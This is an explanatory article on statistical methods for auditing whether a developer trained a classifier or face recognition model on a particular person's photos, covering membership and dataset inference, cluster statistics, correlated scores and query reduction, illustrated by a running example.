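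With 50,000 training records and 900 noise features, the trace each record leaves is 0.13 standard deviations. A test on one record would be right 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. A test that compared the average of the whole training set with the average of as many new records would be wrong about once in 10²⁶ attempts. The size of the training set doesn't affect this error rate, because a larger set weakens the trace of each record but gives the owner more records to average.

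Ana can't take advantage of this, since she has 20 photos and not the whole training set. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, worked out what happens in the same linear model when the auditor tests only k of the m records. With the threshold halfway between the results expected for theft and for innocence,

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m))).

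For 20 records out of 50,000, again with 900 noise features, this is 42%. A threshold strict enough to cut false positives to 1% would detect only about 3% of thefts.

Szyller and colleagues also object to the large number of noise features. When the features that determine the label are weak, that much noise makes the classifier inaccurate. Under their assumptions, a classifier with 1,000 noise features could be right on at most 62% of new records, while one with 10 could be right on 99.9%. But with only 10 noise features and 50,000 training records, the formula gives a false positive rate of 31% even if the owner tests 10,000 of those records.

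Real neural networks don't follow the linear model closely, and Maini and colleagues got much better results on them than the formula suggests. Their black-box test needs only the model's predicted labels. It adds random noise to a picture in growing steps until the label changes, and repeats this 30 times to estimate how far the picture is from the boundary. A small network, trained on the owner's model, turns the 30 distances into a score, and a standard t-test compares the scores of private and public pictures. With just 10 private pictures from CIFAR-10, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁰ for a network of a different design trained on the owner's data, and 0.68 for an independent network trained on other data.

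The owner had a big advantage in that experiment because the scoring network could learn from a model known to have been trained on the private pictures. Ana has no such model unless her auditor builds one. The test also takes many queries, up to 30,000 for 100 pictures, which would be about 6,000 for her 20 photos.

The independent network's 0.68 may also make false accusations look less likely than they are. Szyller and colleagues tested networks trained on separate data from the same source as the owner's, and the black-box method confidently identified innocent networks as stolen. They argue that networks trained on similar data behave too similarly for the test to tell them apart. The test could also miss stolen networks, because a thief could avoid detection by using adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to its inputs but lowers its accuracy by about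 6 to 13 percentage points.

### One document against a collection

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) measures more directly what combining evidence achieves. It tests OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released the training data and the order in which they were used. The study used text, not photos, so its numbers don't transfer to a gender classifier, but its design is unusually good.

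The researchers collected 7,814 pairs of documents, matching the two in each pair for source, length and how hard they were for the model to predict. They picked one document from each pair at random, then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training (a token is a word or part of a word), replacing a small part of the original data with the chosen documents. The institute's own model was trained on the same data in the same order apart from those replacements, so it was an almost ideal reference model, which no outside auditor would have.

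The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before, with one document in each pair appearing once in the new training run. In 85% of pairs, training raised the model's probability for the included document by more than for its partner. Yet at a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected only 3.8% of the included documents. Averaging scores over several documents made a large difference:

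| Documents averaged | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.767 |
| 10 | 0.949 |
| 20 | 0.990 |

Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 pairs would be enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time with a false positive rate of 5%. Because of that rate, the result isn't directly comparable with the 3.8%. At a rate of 1%, the formula used earlier for Ana's photos gives about 20 pairs. Ana would need 112 photos to achieve the same result, because the average difference within a pair was 0.71 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.3 assumed for her photos.

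The result depends heavily on the reference model. The test needed 14 pairs instead of 13 with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order. It needed 87 with one that an outsider could easily obtain, the public version of the model from just before the repeated stage.

Combining evidence also depends on comparing items of the same kind. Training the model on some scientific papers made even papers the researchers had left out easier for it to predict, and this effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of including a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 left-out papers with posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

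Averaging results over more photos reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove a consistent difference between the person's photos and the comparison photos. If the company trained its classifier on many studio portraits and the person's photos are also studio portraits, comparing them with other people's holiday snaps could suggest that the person's photos were used in training even if they weren't. Testing 100 photos instead of 20 would then make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

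### Where the burden of proof lies

The tests above start from the hypothesis that the developer didn't use the data, and accuse the developer only if the results would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. Ensembled Membership Auditing (EMA), which Huang, Li and Li (2021), in *EMA*, designed for checking whether a developer has removed data from a model, starts from the opposite hypothesis. It has two steps:

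1. The auditor trains a model on other, similar data and uses it to set cut-offs for three measures: whether the model's answer is correct, how confident it is in the correct label, and how concentrated its probabilities are on a few labels. The auditor then submits each record to the audited model and marks it 1 if it reaches at least one cut-off, and 0 otherwise.
2. The auditor compares the list of marks with a list containing only 1s, using a statistical test such as a t-test. The null hypothesis is that both lists come from the same distribution, as they should if the model memorised all the records. If the p-value is 0.1 or less, the auditor rejects this and concludes that the model did not memorise the dataset.

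A high p-value means only that the auditor couldn't rule out use. Even a p-value of 1 is compatible with use and may be just as compatible with non-use. Huang and colleagues describe their score as the probability that the model memorised the data, but the score is a p-value, which doesn't measure that probability.

This could mislead the auditor in Ana's case. If the model that sets the cut-offs is right more often on its own training data than on new data, the best cut-off for the first measure is a correct answer. Since reaching one cut-off is enough, every correctly classified photo gets a 1. A good gender classifier might be right about all 20 of Ana's photos without having trained on any of them. Her list would then contain only 1s, and the test couldn't reject the hypothesis that the company used her photos. Even two 0s would give a p-value of about 0.15, so the auditor would need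 at least three to conclude that the company had not used them.

EMA did much better in the experiments because the sets were far larger. One experiment used a classifier that sorted chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "normal", so it had two labels, like a gender classifier. Huang and colleagues trained it on 4,000 X-rays and tested them in five sets of 800. Every training set scored 1.00, and a set of 800 new X-rays from the same collection scored 0.00. With 800 records, a small share of 0s is enough for a clear rejection. The three measures separated training records from new ones less well here than in an experiment on handwritten digits, which had ten labels. The researchers suggest that having only two labels may be the reason.

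The choice of null hypothesis decides who benefits when the evidence is weak:

| | Null: the developer did not use the data | Null: the developer used the data |
|---|---|---|
| Error that the test limits | Accusing an innocent developer | Clearing a developer that used the data |
| A rejection supports | Use | Non-use |
| If the evidence is weak | No accusation | No clearance |
| Who has to provide the evidence | The person alleging use | The developer claiming non-use |

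EMA's choice makes sense for its original purpose. If a patient withdraws consent and a hospital says it has removed the patient's scans from a model, it is reasonable to expect the hospital to provide evidence. But Ana is accusing a company whose training data she has never seen, so her auditor should start by assuming that the company didn't use her photos. If the test finds no evidence of use, she still can't conclude that the assumption is true.

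### How much of the data the developer used

An auditor can also ask what fraction of the photos the company used. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?* that yes-or-no tests for whether a dataset was used are unreliable when the developer used only part of it. Such a test could return "used" when the true fraction was 50% and "not used" when it was 60%.

They estimate the fraction by correcting a simple count. Suppose a photo-level test flags 30% of member photos and 10% of non-member photos. If the company used a fraction p of the photos, the test should flag a share of 0.3p + 0.1(1 − p). Solving for p gives

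estimated fraction = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

If the test flags 100 of 500 photos, the estimated share used in training is (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.3 − 0.1), or 50%. Without the correction, the estimate would be 20%. The auditor gets the two error rates from reference models trained on random halves of the person's photos, together with other data.

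In tests with sets of 500 pictures of objects and 42 reference models, the corrected estimates had an average error of 1 to 7 percentage points across six combinations of network and dataset, measured at the true fraction where the error was largest. Counting flags without the correction gave errors of 4 to 29 points. With only one reference model, the corrected estimates were off by 5 to 18 points. The method assumes that the photos the developer chose are about as easy to detect as the rest. When the developer deliberately picked the most or least informative pictures, the error rose from 6 points to 11.

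Ana has too few photos for this to be much use. If the test flagged 4 of her 20 photos, the estimate would again be 50%, but Tong and colleagues' formula would give a 95% confidence interval from −46% to 146%, which covers every possible answer. With 500 photos flagged at the same rate, the interval would run from 32% to 68%. Tong and colleagues use the formula only with more than 30 records, because it relies on the average being roughly normally distributed.

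Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, published in June, avoid reference models by treating the scores as a mixture:

scores of all the photos = π · (scores of members) + (1 − π) · (scores of non-members),

where each term is a distribution and π is the fraction used. If the auditor knows what non-member scores look like, a statistical program can estimate how much of the mixture they can't explain. This works only if some member scores are distinctive. If half the members scored exactly like non-members, a company that had used every photo might appear to have used half.

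The researchers create non-members by altering each picture with an image generator. Since generators leave subtle artefacts, the audited model might respond to those instead of to membership. The researchers therefore pass the original pictures through the generator's autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds them, so that both sets have similar artefacts. The generator must also be a different type from the audited model, because a model tends to perform unusually well on pictures from its own type of generator.

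They tested the method on five image generators, not on classifiers. For one with 1.5 billion parameters, the best version of the method had an average error of 6 percentage points on sets of 1,000 pictures. The whole process took about 43 minutes on one graphics processor, whereas training a single reference model would have taken more than 1,500 hours. With 100 pictures, the errors for that generator ranged from 10 to 20 points, depending on the statistical program. For the only diffusion model, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise, the errors were at least 20 points even with 1,000 pictures.

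In the experiments, the developer had used at least some photos from every set, so the results don't show what the method would estimate for someone whose photos the developer never used. Without the autoencoder step, the method overestimated the fraction of photos used when the true value was small, so an auditor shouldn't treat a low estimate as evidence that the company used any of Ana's photos.

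## Face recognition models and how closely a person's photos cluster

The methods described so far score each photo separately and then combine the scores. With a face recognition model, the auditor can instead test all of a person's photos at once by measuring how close together their embeddings are.

Suppose the company that sells the gender classifier also sells a face recognition model, and Ana suspects it used her photos to train that too. If it did, training would have pulled the embeddings of her photos closer together, which requires the network to learn to ignore whatever varies between them, such as her glasses or the lighting. New photos of Ana vary in similar ways, so the embeddings of photos the company never had may also lie closer together than those of someone who wasn't in the training data.

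Training a face recognition model strongly pulls photos of the same person together in the embedding space. Each person in the training set has a direction in that space, and the loss depends on the angle between a photo's embedding and the direction of the person shown. ArcFace, a widely used loss, adds 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to this angle. A photo 30 degrees from the person's direction counts as 59 degrees away, so training keeps pulling it closer even when the model could already identify the person. Training does not do this to photos of people outside the training set.

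### Measuring the cluster

The simplest measure is the mean pairwise cosine similarity. For k photos with embeddings e₁ to eₖ,

s̄ = 2/(k(k−1)) · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ),

where the sum covers every pair of photos once. The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three arrows on a flat page are enough for an example. Suppose the second photo lies between the other two:

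| | Photos 1 and 2 | Photos 2 and 3 | Photos 1 and 3 | s̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana not in the training set | 30°, cosine 0.87 | 30°, cosine 0.87 | 60°, cosine 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Ana in the training set | 20°, cosine 0.94 | 20°, cosine 0.94 | 40°, cosine 0.77 | 0.88 |

The auditor sees only one of these rows, and 0.88 means little without scores for strangers with similar photos. Ana's 20 photos form 190 pairs, but these pairs provide far less evidence than 190 independent measurements would, because each photo appears in 19 of them.

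*User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning* (2022) tested whether the clustering of a person's photos reveals that the person was in the training data, using models that match pedestrians between surveillance cameras. The attack used the average distance between a person's photos and the average distance from the photos to their centre. Half of the 300 people tested were in the training data. With photos the model had never seen, the attack correctly classified 67% of people in one collection and 74% in another. With the actual training photos, it correctly classified 92% and 78%. Training on a person therefore affected how the model represented new photos of them, though in the first collection much of the evidence came from the particular photos used in training.

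The attack also worked better on people with more photos in the training set. In the first collection, it detected 69% of members with at least 22 training photos, but only 36% to 45% of those with 8 to 16. If a company had copied just two photos of Ana, training on them would probably have tightened her cluster much less.

### Why this fails for a gender classifier

Training a gender classifier makes its outputs for Ana's photos more similar to its outputs for every other woman's photos. If two of her photos both get a probability of 0.997, that is no sign that the company trained on her photos, because photos of two different women would often get the same result.

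An auditor with white-box access could compare the classifier's activations instead. A network trained only to classify gender can learn features that help distinguish individuals. But those features can also distinguish people it wasn't trained on, so telling Ana apart from other people isn't evidence that it was trained on her photos.

In *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025) report an experiment closer to Ana's case. They trained a network to recognise attributes such as blond hair in CelebA photos of 256 people, with about 22 photos of each. Each person had a separate final layer, and the rest of the network was shared. The attack used only the embeddings from the shared part. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 61.2% of the people in the training data when given eight of their training photos, but only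 2.9% when given four new photos. Using fewer photos may explain some of the drop. Even so, 2.9% is low for a model whose training kept track of which photos belonged to which person, which a gender classifier's training does not do.

The effect also differed in direction, with members' embeddings in these image models *more* spread out than non-members' on the measure that gave those detection rates. An auditor who assumed that members form tighter clusters would have tended to identify the wrong people as members.

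### From similarity scores to a verdict

Chen and colleagues designed FACE-AUDITOR, an early complete auditing system, for services that return similarity scores but not embeddings. It works like this:

1. The auditor takes a collection of face photos and divides the people into members and non-members. The auditor trains a reference model on half of each member's photos and keeps the other half for testing.
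2. For each person, the auditor builds a probing set. This consists of a few photos to enrol in the model, sometimes alongside photos of other people, and several more photos of the same person to submit as queries.
3. The reference model returns a similarity score between each query photo and the person's enrolled photos.
4. The auditor also compares the image files directly, for example by calculating the cosine similarity of their pixels. Chen and colleagues call the results reference features.
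5. The auditor trains a small neural network, the auditor network, to distinguish members from non-members using both sets of numbers.
6. The auditor repeats steps 2 to 4 with Ana's photos and the audited model, and the auditor network gives a verdict.

The auditor holds back half of each member's photos in step 1, so the auditor network learns to recognise members from photos the model didn't train on. The model may well not have trained on Ana's probe photos either.

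The reference features correct for groups of photos that would score highly anyway. Almost any model will give a high similarity score to two photos taken a second apart. A high score is stronger evidence that the photos were used in training when the image files look very different. On one collection, adding these features raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.96 for one type of model and from 0.58 to 0.90 for another.

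### What the 99% accuracy depends on

Chen and colleagues report accuracy of up to 99%. They tested three types of model. SiameseNet compares photos two at a time. ProtoNet averages the embeddings of each person's enrolled photos and measures how far a new photo is from the average, while RelationNet uses a small trained network for that last comparison. Here are the results from one set of experiments, with false positive rates in brackets:

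| Photo collection | People in the audited model's training set | SiameseNet | ProtoNet | RelationNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMDFaces | 80 | 100% (0%) | 81% (21%) | 86% (14%) |
| WebFace | about 330 | 100% (0.05%) | 76% (21%) | 86% (12%) |
| VGGFace2 | about 2,100 | 99% (2%) | 77% (23%) | 83% (13%) |
| CelebA | about 2,540 | 94% (11%) | 66% (34%) | 74% (28%) |

The tests had equal numbers of members and non-members. Only SiameseNet came near 99%. For ProtoNet, the system wrongly identified between a fifth and a third of non-members as members, far too many for an audit like Ana's.

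The training sets also made members unusually easy to detect. The developer had used half of each member's photos, or 50 per person in three of the collections and 10 in CelebA. The models were small, with four main layers, and some weren't very good at recognising faces. SiameseNet was right in 78% of tests on UMDFaces training photos but only 50% of tests on new ones. Chen and colleagues also tried larger networks pretrained on other pictures, which usually made little difference to the audit. The audit's high accuracy is therefore more likely due to the small number of people in the training sets than to the small networks.

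The auditor doesn't need photos from the same source as the developer's. When the reference model was a SiameseNet trained on VGGFace2 and the audited one was trained on WebFace, the system was still 95% accurate. But the audit could fail if the auditor guessed the wrong type of model. With a RelationNet as the reference model, accuracy in auditing a ProtoNet fell to 50–51%.

Chen and colleagues also tried the two distance measures from the pedestrian study on their face models. The measures were right 58% to 65% of the time on SiameseNet and about half the time on the other two models. The researchers suspect accuracy was low because the measures don't account for how far a person's photos lie from everyone else's.

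In *SLMIA-SR*, Chen, Zhang and Song (2023) audited models that recognise people by voice, using 21 measures of how close together a speaker's recordings lie and 82 of how far they lie from other speakers' recordings. Since an auditor won't know whether the developer used the recordings being tested, they trained their attack on both recordings that had been used in training and recordings that hadn't. With ten recordings per person, none of them used in training, the attack detected an average of 10.2% of the people whose other recordings had been used, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When the reference model's data or design differed from the audited model's, the detection rate fell to just over 2% in the worst case.

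The voice attack generally worked better on models trained on 521 speakers than on models trained on 1,222 speakers from another collection. The researchers suggest that a model memorises each speaker more when it is trained on fewer, but the two collections also differed in other ways.

### More people in the training set, weaker evidence

Öztürk and Marcel, at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, tested the effect of training-set size directly in July 2026. They trained 180 face recognition models, one for every combination of these options:

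| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34, 50 or 100 |
| Loss | ArcFace, CosFace or MagFace |
| People in the training set | 1,000, 10,000, 50,000, 100,000 or all 205,990 |
| Passes through the data | 5, 10, 20 or 40 |

This is called a factorial design, and it makes it possible to separate the effect of each factor from the others. All the training photos came from WebFace4M, a collection of about four million face photos. For each person, the researchers calculated four statistics:

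- *Mean pairwise cosine similarity*, as in the example above.
- *Concentration*, which depends on the length of the average embedding. Each embedding has a length of 1, so the average is nearly as long if they all point in similar directions and shorter if they are spread out.
- *Penalised logit*, which compares each photo with the average of the person's other photos and applies the same margin as the training loss.
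- *Prototype loss*, which imitates the training loss by comparing how close a person's photos are to their own average with how close they are to other people.

The last two require the loss settings from training, which a company may not publish. The first two are more alike than they look. If R is the length of the average embedding, then

R² = 1/k + (1 − 1/k) · s̄,

so they rank people identically when everyone has the same number of photos. In the study, the number varied, and this affects concentration. With an s̄ of 0.6, somebody with 2 photos has an R² of 0.80 and somebody with 20 has 0.62, so having fewer photos makes a person look more like a member. To use this statistic, Ana's auditor would have to compare her with strangers who have about as many photos as she does.

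The fairest test used up to 2,500 members and 2,500 people from WebFace4M whom the developer had left out of training. Öztürk and Marcel also trained a small network to fuse the four statistics into one score. The table shows the range of AUCs across the nine combinations of network and loss after 40 passes:

| People in the training set | Best single statistic | All four fused |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
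| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

The test was almost perfect with 1,000 people but much weaker with 100,000, and too weak for most accusations. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, an AUC of 0.73 means the test detects about 7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and an AUC of 0.80 means it detects about 13%. Ana might do worse still, because the probe photos were probably ones the model had trained on. Öztürk and Marcel don't mention holding back any of the members' photos.

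A simplified calculation by Abascal and colleagues helps to explain the decline. They replaced the neural network with an average of data from T people and tested whether the average leaned towards one person's new data. The expected lean is proportional to 1/T, but its random variation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. The gap between members and non-members, measured in standard deviations, therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so doubling the number of people would cut it by 29%. In real face models, the AUCs for the best single statistic correspond to a cut of roughly half between 50,000 and 100,000 people, which is a faster decline than the calculation predicts.

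Longer training strengthened the evidence, but less so in large training sets. Going from 5 passes to 40 raised the average AUC for cosine similarity by 0.38 with 10,000 people in the training set and by 0.16 with 100,000. With 1,000 people, the AUC was close to 1 after 10 passes.

The loss and the size of the network had little effect across the 180 models as a whole, but size did matter in the hardest case, with 100,000 people and 40 passes. The best single statistic there had an AUC of 0.64 or 0.65 for 34-layer networks and 0.71 to 0.73 for 100-layer ones.

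Training on more people makes a face recognition model more accurate, so developers have a good reason to do it even if they don't care about privacy. On a test of whether two photos show the same person, the 50-layer ArcFace model had an error rate of 34.3% when trained on 1,000 people and 2.1% when trained on all 205,990. Models trained on few people are the easiest to audit, but hardly anybody would buy them because of their high error rates.

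### Pose and image quality

Pose also affects how tightly a person's photos cluster. Öztürk and Marcel tested this with two sets of photos of the same 500 people, none of whom were in the training data. One set had only frontal views, while the other also had profiles. Including profiles spread out each person's embeddings, which made these non-members easier to distinguish from members.

The researchers then compared this effect with the effect of training. For models trained on 100,000 people, they took 0.71 as a typical AUC when all the photos come from the same collection, which is 0.21 above guessing. They calculated that a change in the non-members' photos as large as the one from frontal views to a mixture would raise the AUC by another 0.26, to 0.97. Because an AUC can't exceed 1, the same change in the scores raises a high AUC less than a middling one. They corrected for this by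 assuming that the scores roughly follow bell curves.

Image quality mattered almost as much. Lowering the quality of one photo in each pair would add 0.22, so the strangers' photos need to match Ana's in both respects.

Frontal photos may even reverse the result. When Öztürk and Marcel compared members with strangers who had only frontal photos, the AUC for cosine similarity in the 50-layer ArcFace model changed like this:

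| People in the training set | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99 |
| 50,000 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.67 |
| 205,990 | 0.76 |

The strangers' frontal photos had most likely begun to cluster more tightly than the members' more varied ones, since it would be strange for the evidence of training to disappear and then return as the training set grew. The reported AUCs would not show this reversal, because the researchers present every AUC as above 0.5, whichever group scores higher. In that case, a test that treats tight clustering as evidence of training would flag more strangers than members.

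The effect of age was weaker and less consistent. For people photographed at widely different ages, one statistic was slightly lower, two were slightly higher and cosine similarity hardly changed.

The researchers also compared non-members from four demographic groups, which the dataset labels African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Demographic group explained about 2% of the variation in three of the statistics and 12% in prototype loss. These effects are small compared with that of training-set size, but they can still make an audit unfair. With one threshold for everyone, an audit would falsely accuse developers more often over people from groups whose photos naturally cluster more tightly.

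### Auditing a large commercial model

The 99% from FACE-AUDITOR and the AUCs of around 0.7 from the 180-model study are compatible. Chen and colleagues audited models trained on at most about 2,540 people, and Öztürk and Marcel's models were also easy to audit at that scale. Chen and colleagues argue that 3,000 people are enough to train the types of model they studied, but the error rates above show how much a modern face recognition model can gain from training on many more people. Two of the face models that DeAlcala and colleagues tested by reading activations were trained on 360,000 people each.

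For a commercial model trained on hundreds of thousands of people or more, the cluster test would probably do no better than it did at 100,000 people, and may do considerably worse. The 180-model study couldn't check this fairly, because training on all 205,990 people left no non-members from the same collection. A larger network or longer training might offset some of the decline. Öztürk and Marcel also note that their four statistics capture only the shape of the cluster, so a method that used the full embeddings might find more evidence. They used only one source of training photos and didn't test models with privacy protections.

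If a company had trained its own model on photos of a few thousand people, the test could still work well. Ana's auditor would need to find out roughly how many people were in the training set before deciding how much to trust the result.

With a large model, it may be easier to identify the collection that the developer used than to detect one person in it. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Have I Seen You?*, trained 11 face recognition models, each on a different collection of computer-generated faces. For each model, they tested 1,000 people from each collection and chose the collection whose people the model separated best from one another. They chose correctly for all 11 models. They also tried to trace the real photos behind the generated faces, and named a correct source for six of the 11 models. Identifying a collection would help Ana only if she knew that it contained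 her photos. Even then, the company might have trained on only a part of the collection that didn't include her.

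## When a person's photos are not one uniform group

The 16% detection rate for Ana's 20 photos rested on the assumptions that the company used all of them and that the random errors in their scores were independent. Few real collections fit these assumptions. Ana took several of her photos at one birthday party, the company may have copied only a few of them, and one picture shows her next to her sister.

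### Correlated scores

A photo can score high by luck. Suppose other people's photos in the training set made the gender classifier unusually confident about women standing in front of brick walls. If Ana has a brick wall at home, all the photos she took there will score higher for the same reason.

Write ρ for the correlation between the scores of any two of her photos. The average of k scores then has

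variance = (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

With no correlation, the variance of the average is 1/k, as before. With a correlation of 0.2 and 20 photos, it is 0.24 instead of 0.05, so the standard deviation is 0.49 instead of 0.22. The training trace of 0.3 is now only 0.61 standard deviations. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate therefore falls from 16% to Φ(0.61 − 2.33), or about 4%.

Adding more photos hardly helps. As k grows, the variance approaches ρ rather than zero, so even an unlimited number of photos would give a detection rate of only about 5%. A set of k correlated photos carries as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ana's 20 photos carry as much as about four independent ones, and no collection with this correlation can carry more than five would.

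An auditor who ignores the correlation also makes false accusations. For 20 independent photos, the threshold for the average is 0.52. If the true correlation is 0.2, about 14% of non-members exceed that threshold instead of 1%. With 200 photos and the threshold for 200 independent ones, 36% exceed it. It is safer to calculate the average for many strangers who have 20 photos each, and set the threshold from how much those averages vary. Each stranger's photos need to resemble one another about as much as Ana's do.

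Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, measured the effect of correlation between comparisons in IJB-C, a standard face recognition test with photos of 3,531 people. The test makes 15.6 million comparisons between different people, but each person appears in many of them, so they are not independent. The researchers repeatedly drew people at random to see how much the error rate varied. At a threshold where one comparison in a million gives a false match, the 15.6 million comparisons were statistically equivalent to only 2.7 million independent ones.

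Near-copies are the easiest source of correlation to remove. Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Different Defects, Different Effects*, looked for them in MS1MV3, a cleaned-up training set of 5.2 million face photos. Keeping one photo from each set of near-copies removed 15% of the collection and affected 89% of the people in it. To represent each person with up to 20 photos, the researchers skipped any photo whose embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to that of one already picked. Ana's auditor could do the same with the party pictures before testing them.

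Similarity between the *training* photos may help the auditor. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) reports that attacks did significantly better when the training records depended on one another than when they were independent. If the company copied Ana's whole party album, the pictures might reinforce one another and leave a trace larger than 0.3. The formula above covers only the noise, so it can't rule this out.

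### When the company used only some of the photos

Suppose the company used 5 of Ana's 20 photos, and the scores are independent again. The other 15 score like a stranger's and dilute the average. If the company used m of the k photos, and each of those scores δ higher as a result,

detection rate = Φ(mδ/√k − 2.33).

With the trace of 0.3, the average detects Ana about 2% of the time, barely more often than it accuses a company that used nothing. The highest score does no better, because a trace of 0.3 almost never lifts a photo over the stricter threshold of 3.29. It overtakes the average only when each photo left a strong trace:

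| Increase in score for each of the 5 photos used | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 11% | 6% |
| 2 | 46% | 41% |
| 3 | 85% | 91% |

The fewer of Ana's photos the company used, the less their scores have to rise before the highest score detects her more often than the average does. If it used only 2 and each scored 2 higher, the highest score would detect her 19% of the time and the average 8%.

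Submitting more photos can therefore weaken a test. If Ana's auditor added 80 photos that the company never had, the 46% in the table would fall to 9%. The auditor should decide in advance which photos the company could plausibly have copied, and include only those. Ana suspects that the company took her photos from her social network, so the auditor should leave out the one on her former employer's website and anything she posted after the company released the classifier.

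*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* found evidence of membership even when the auditor held only a small fraction of a user's records. But the developer had trained on all of that user's records, so the auditor held no unused records that could weaken the evidence. An auditor who holds 5 photos that the company used is much better off than one who holds those 5 and 15 that it didn't use.

### People with 2 photos and people with 200

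An auditor may want to test other people besides Ana, and some will have far more photos than others. A threshold that suits 20 photos doesn't suit 2 or 200. In this table, the scores are independent except in the last row, and the company used either all of a person's photos or none:

| | 2 photos | 20 photos | 200 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives if the average must exceed 0.52 | 23% | 1% | almost 0% |
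| False positives if the highest score must exceed 3.29 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Members detected by the average, thresholds corrected | 3% | 16% | 97% |
| The same with a correlation of 0.2 | 3% | 4% | 5% |

A fixed threshold for a person's average score produces false positives for people with few photos, because an average of only a few scores varies widely. A fixed threshold for the highest score produces them for people with many photos, because each photo adds another chance of a high score by luck. To keep the false positive rate at 1% for everyone, the highest-score rule needs a threshold of 2.57 for a person with 2 photos and 3.89 for a person with 200.

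Corrected thresholds equalise the false accusation rates but not the detection rates. Somebody with 2 photos learns almost nothing from a negative result, while for somebody with 200 independent photos it would be good evidence that the company didn't use the collection. This advantage is unreliable, because even a modest correlation between the photos removes nearly all of it, as the last row shows.

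The number of a person's photos in the training set also affects how easily they can be detected, and the auditor can't correct for it. Tao and Shokri (2024), in *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, found that celebrities with more training photos were generally easier to detect. The same was true of people in the pedestrian study.

### Testing with photos the company never had

Ana may have deleted the photos that the company copied, or may never have owned them. Her auditor then has to test other photos of her. Tao and Shokri developed a method for this situation, which they call range membership inference. A range is a set of possible inputs around a central one:

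R = {x′ : d(x′, x) ≤ ε},

where x is the central photo, d is some measure of difference and ε is the largest difference allowed. The test asks whether the training set contained anything in R. The measure d can be anything that suits the purpose, such as the number of words that differ between two sentences. If d treats all photos of one person as close together and everyone else's as far away, R is every possible photo of Ana, and the question is the same as person-level membership.

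The auditor can't test every photo of Ana, only a sample. Tao and Shokri argue against using the highest score in the sample, because that makes sense only if the sample includes a training photo and no other photo gets a high score by mistake. They use a trimmed average instead. With real photos, they drop the lowest scores, which are least likely to carry evidence. With artificially altered photos, they drop the highest, because a strange-looking picture can get a high score for reasons unrelated to training.

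One of their experiments closely resembles Ana's case. They trained small networks to predict facial attributes in CelebA photos, using half of the photos of each of 5,090 celebrities. The classifier they audited was right 87% of the time and was trained without using the identity of the person in each photo. They then tested it with the other half of those celebrities' photos, between 1 and 18 per person, and with photos of celebrities they had left out entirely. Compared with testing one photo per person, the trimmed average raised the AUC by 0.05 when they scored the photos with RMIA and by 0.04 with LiRA.

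But at a false positive rate of 1%, the trimmed average detected only 1.4% of the members with RMIA and 1.1% with LiRA. Both figures are close to guessing and slightly worse than the 1.7% from a single photo. Tao and Shokri include these rates only for interested readers and judge the method by AUC, which matters less for an audit like Ana's. The unequal numbers of photos may partly explain the low rates. The researchers used one threshold for everyone, so strangers with only one or two photos, whose averages vary most, would have raised it. They also trained only four CelebA models, which is very few for LiRA.

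Detection improved steadily as Tao and Shokri included more of the training photos in the sample, up to half. The same happened in the pedestrian study, *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning*. In its first collection, the test detected 50% of members when the auditor had none of the training photos, 66% with a quarter of them and 80% with half. Ana should therefore give her auditor any photo the company might have used, even a bad one.

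### Fewer queries

Even if an auditor has the right photo, the model may have been trained only on altered versions of it, because developers often flip, crop or recolour photos at random during training. In *Is This Data Point In your Training Set?*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Saha and Nova (2025) found that flipping CIFAR-10 training pictures from left to right lowered their average membership score from 0.81 to 0.33.

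An auditor can allow for this by testing many altered versions of each photo, but every version costs a query, and a service may limit queries or notice the pattern. Saha and Nova reduced the number with an idea from group testing, which dates from the Second World War. To find the few soldiers with syphilis, doctors could mix blood from several men and test the mixture once. The thesis applies the idea to 50 altered versions of a picture:

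1. A standard network describes each version by its visual features.
2. A clustering program finds eight centres among these descriptions, and each version joins the groups around its three nearest centres.
3. The auditor submits only the most central version in each group to the audited model, which takes eight queries instead of 50.
4. The auditor marks each group positive or negative, depending on whether its representative's score passes a threshold.
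5. A decoding program uses the overlaps between groups to estimate a score for each of the 50 versions, and the auditor takes a trimmed average.

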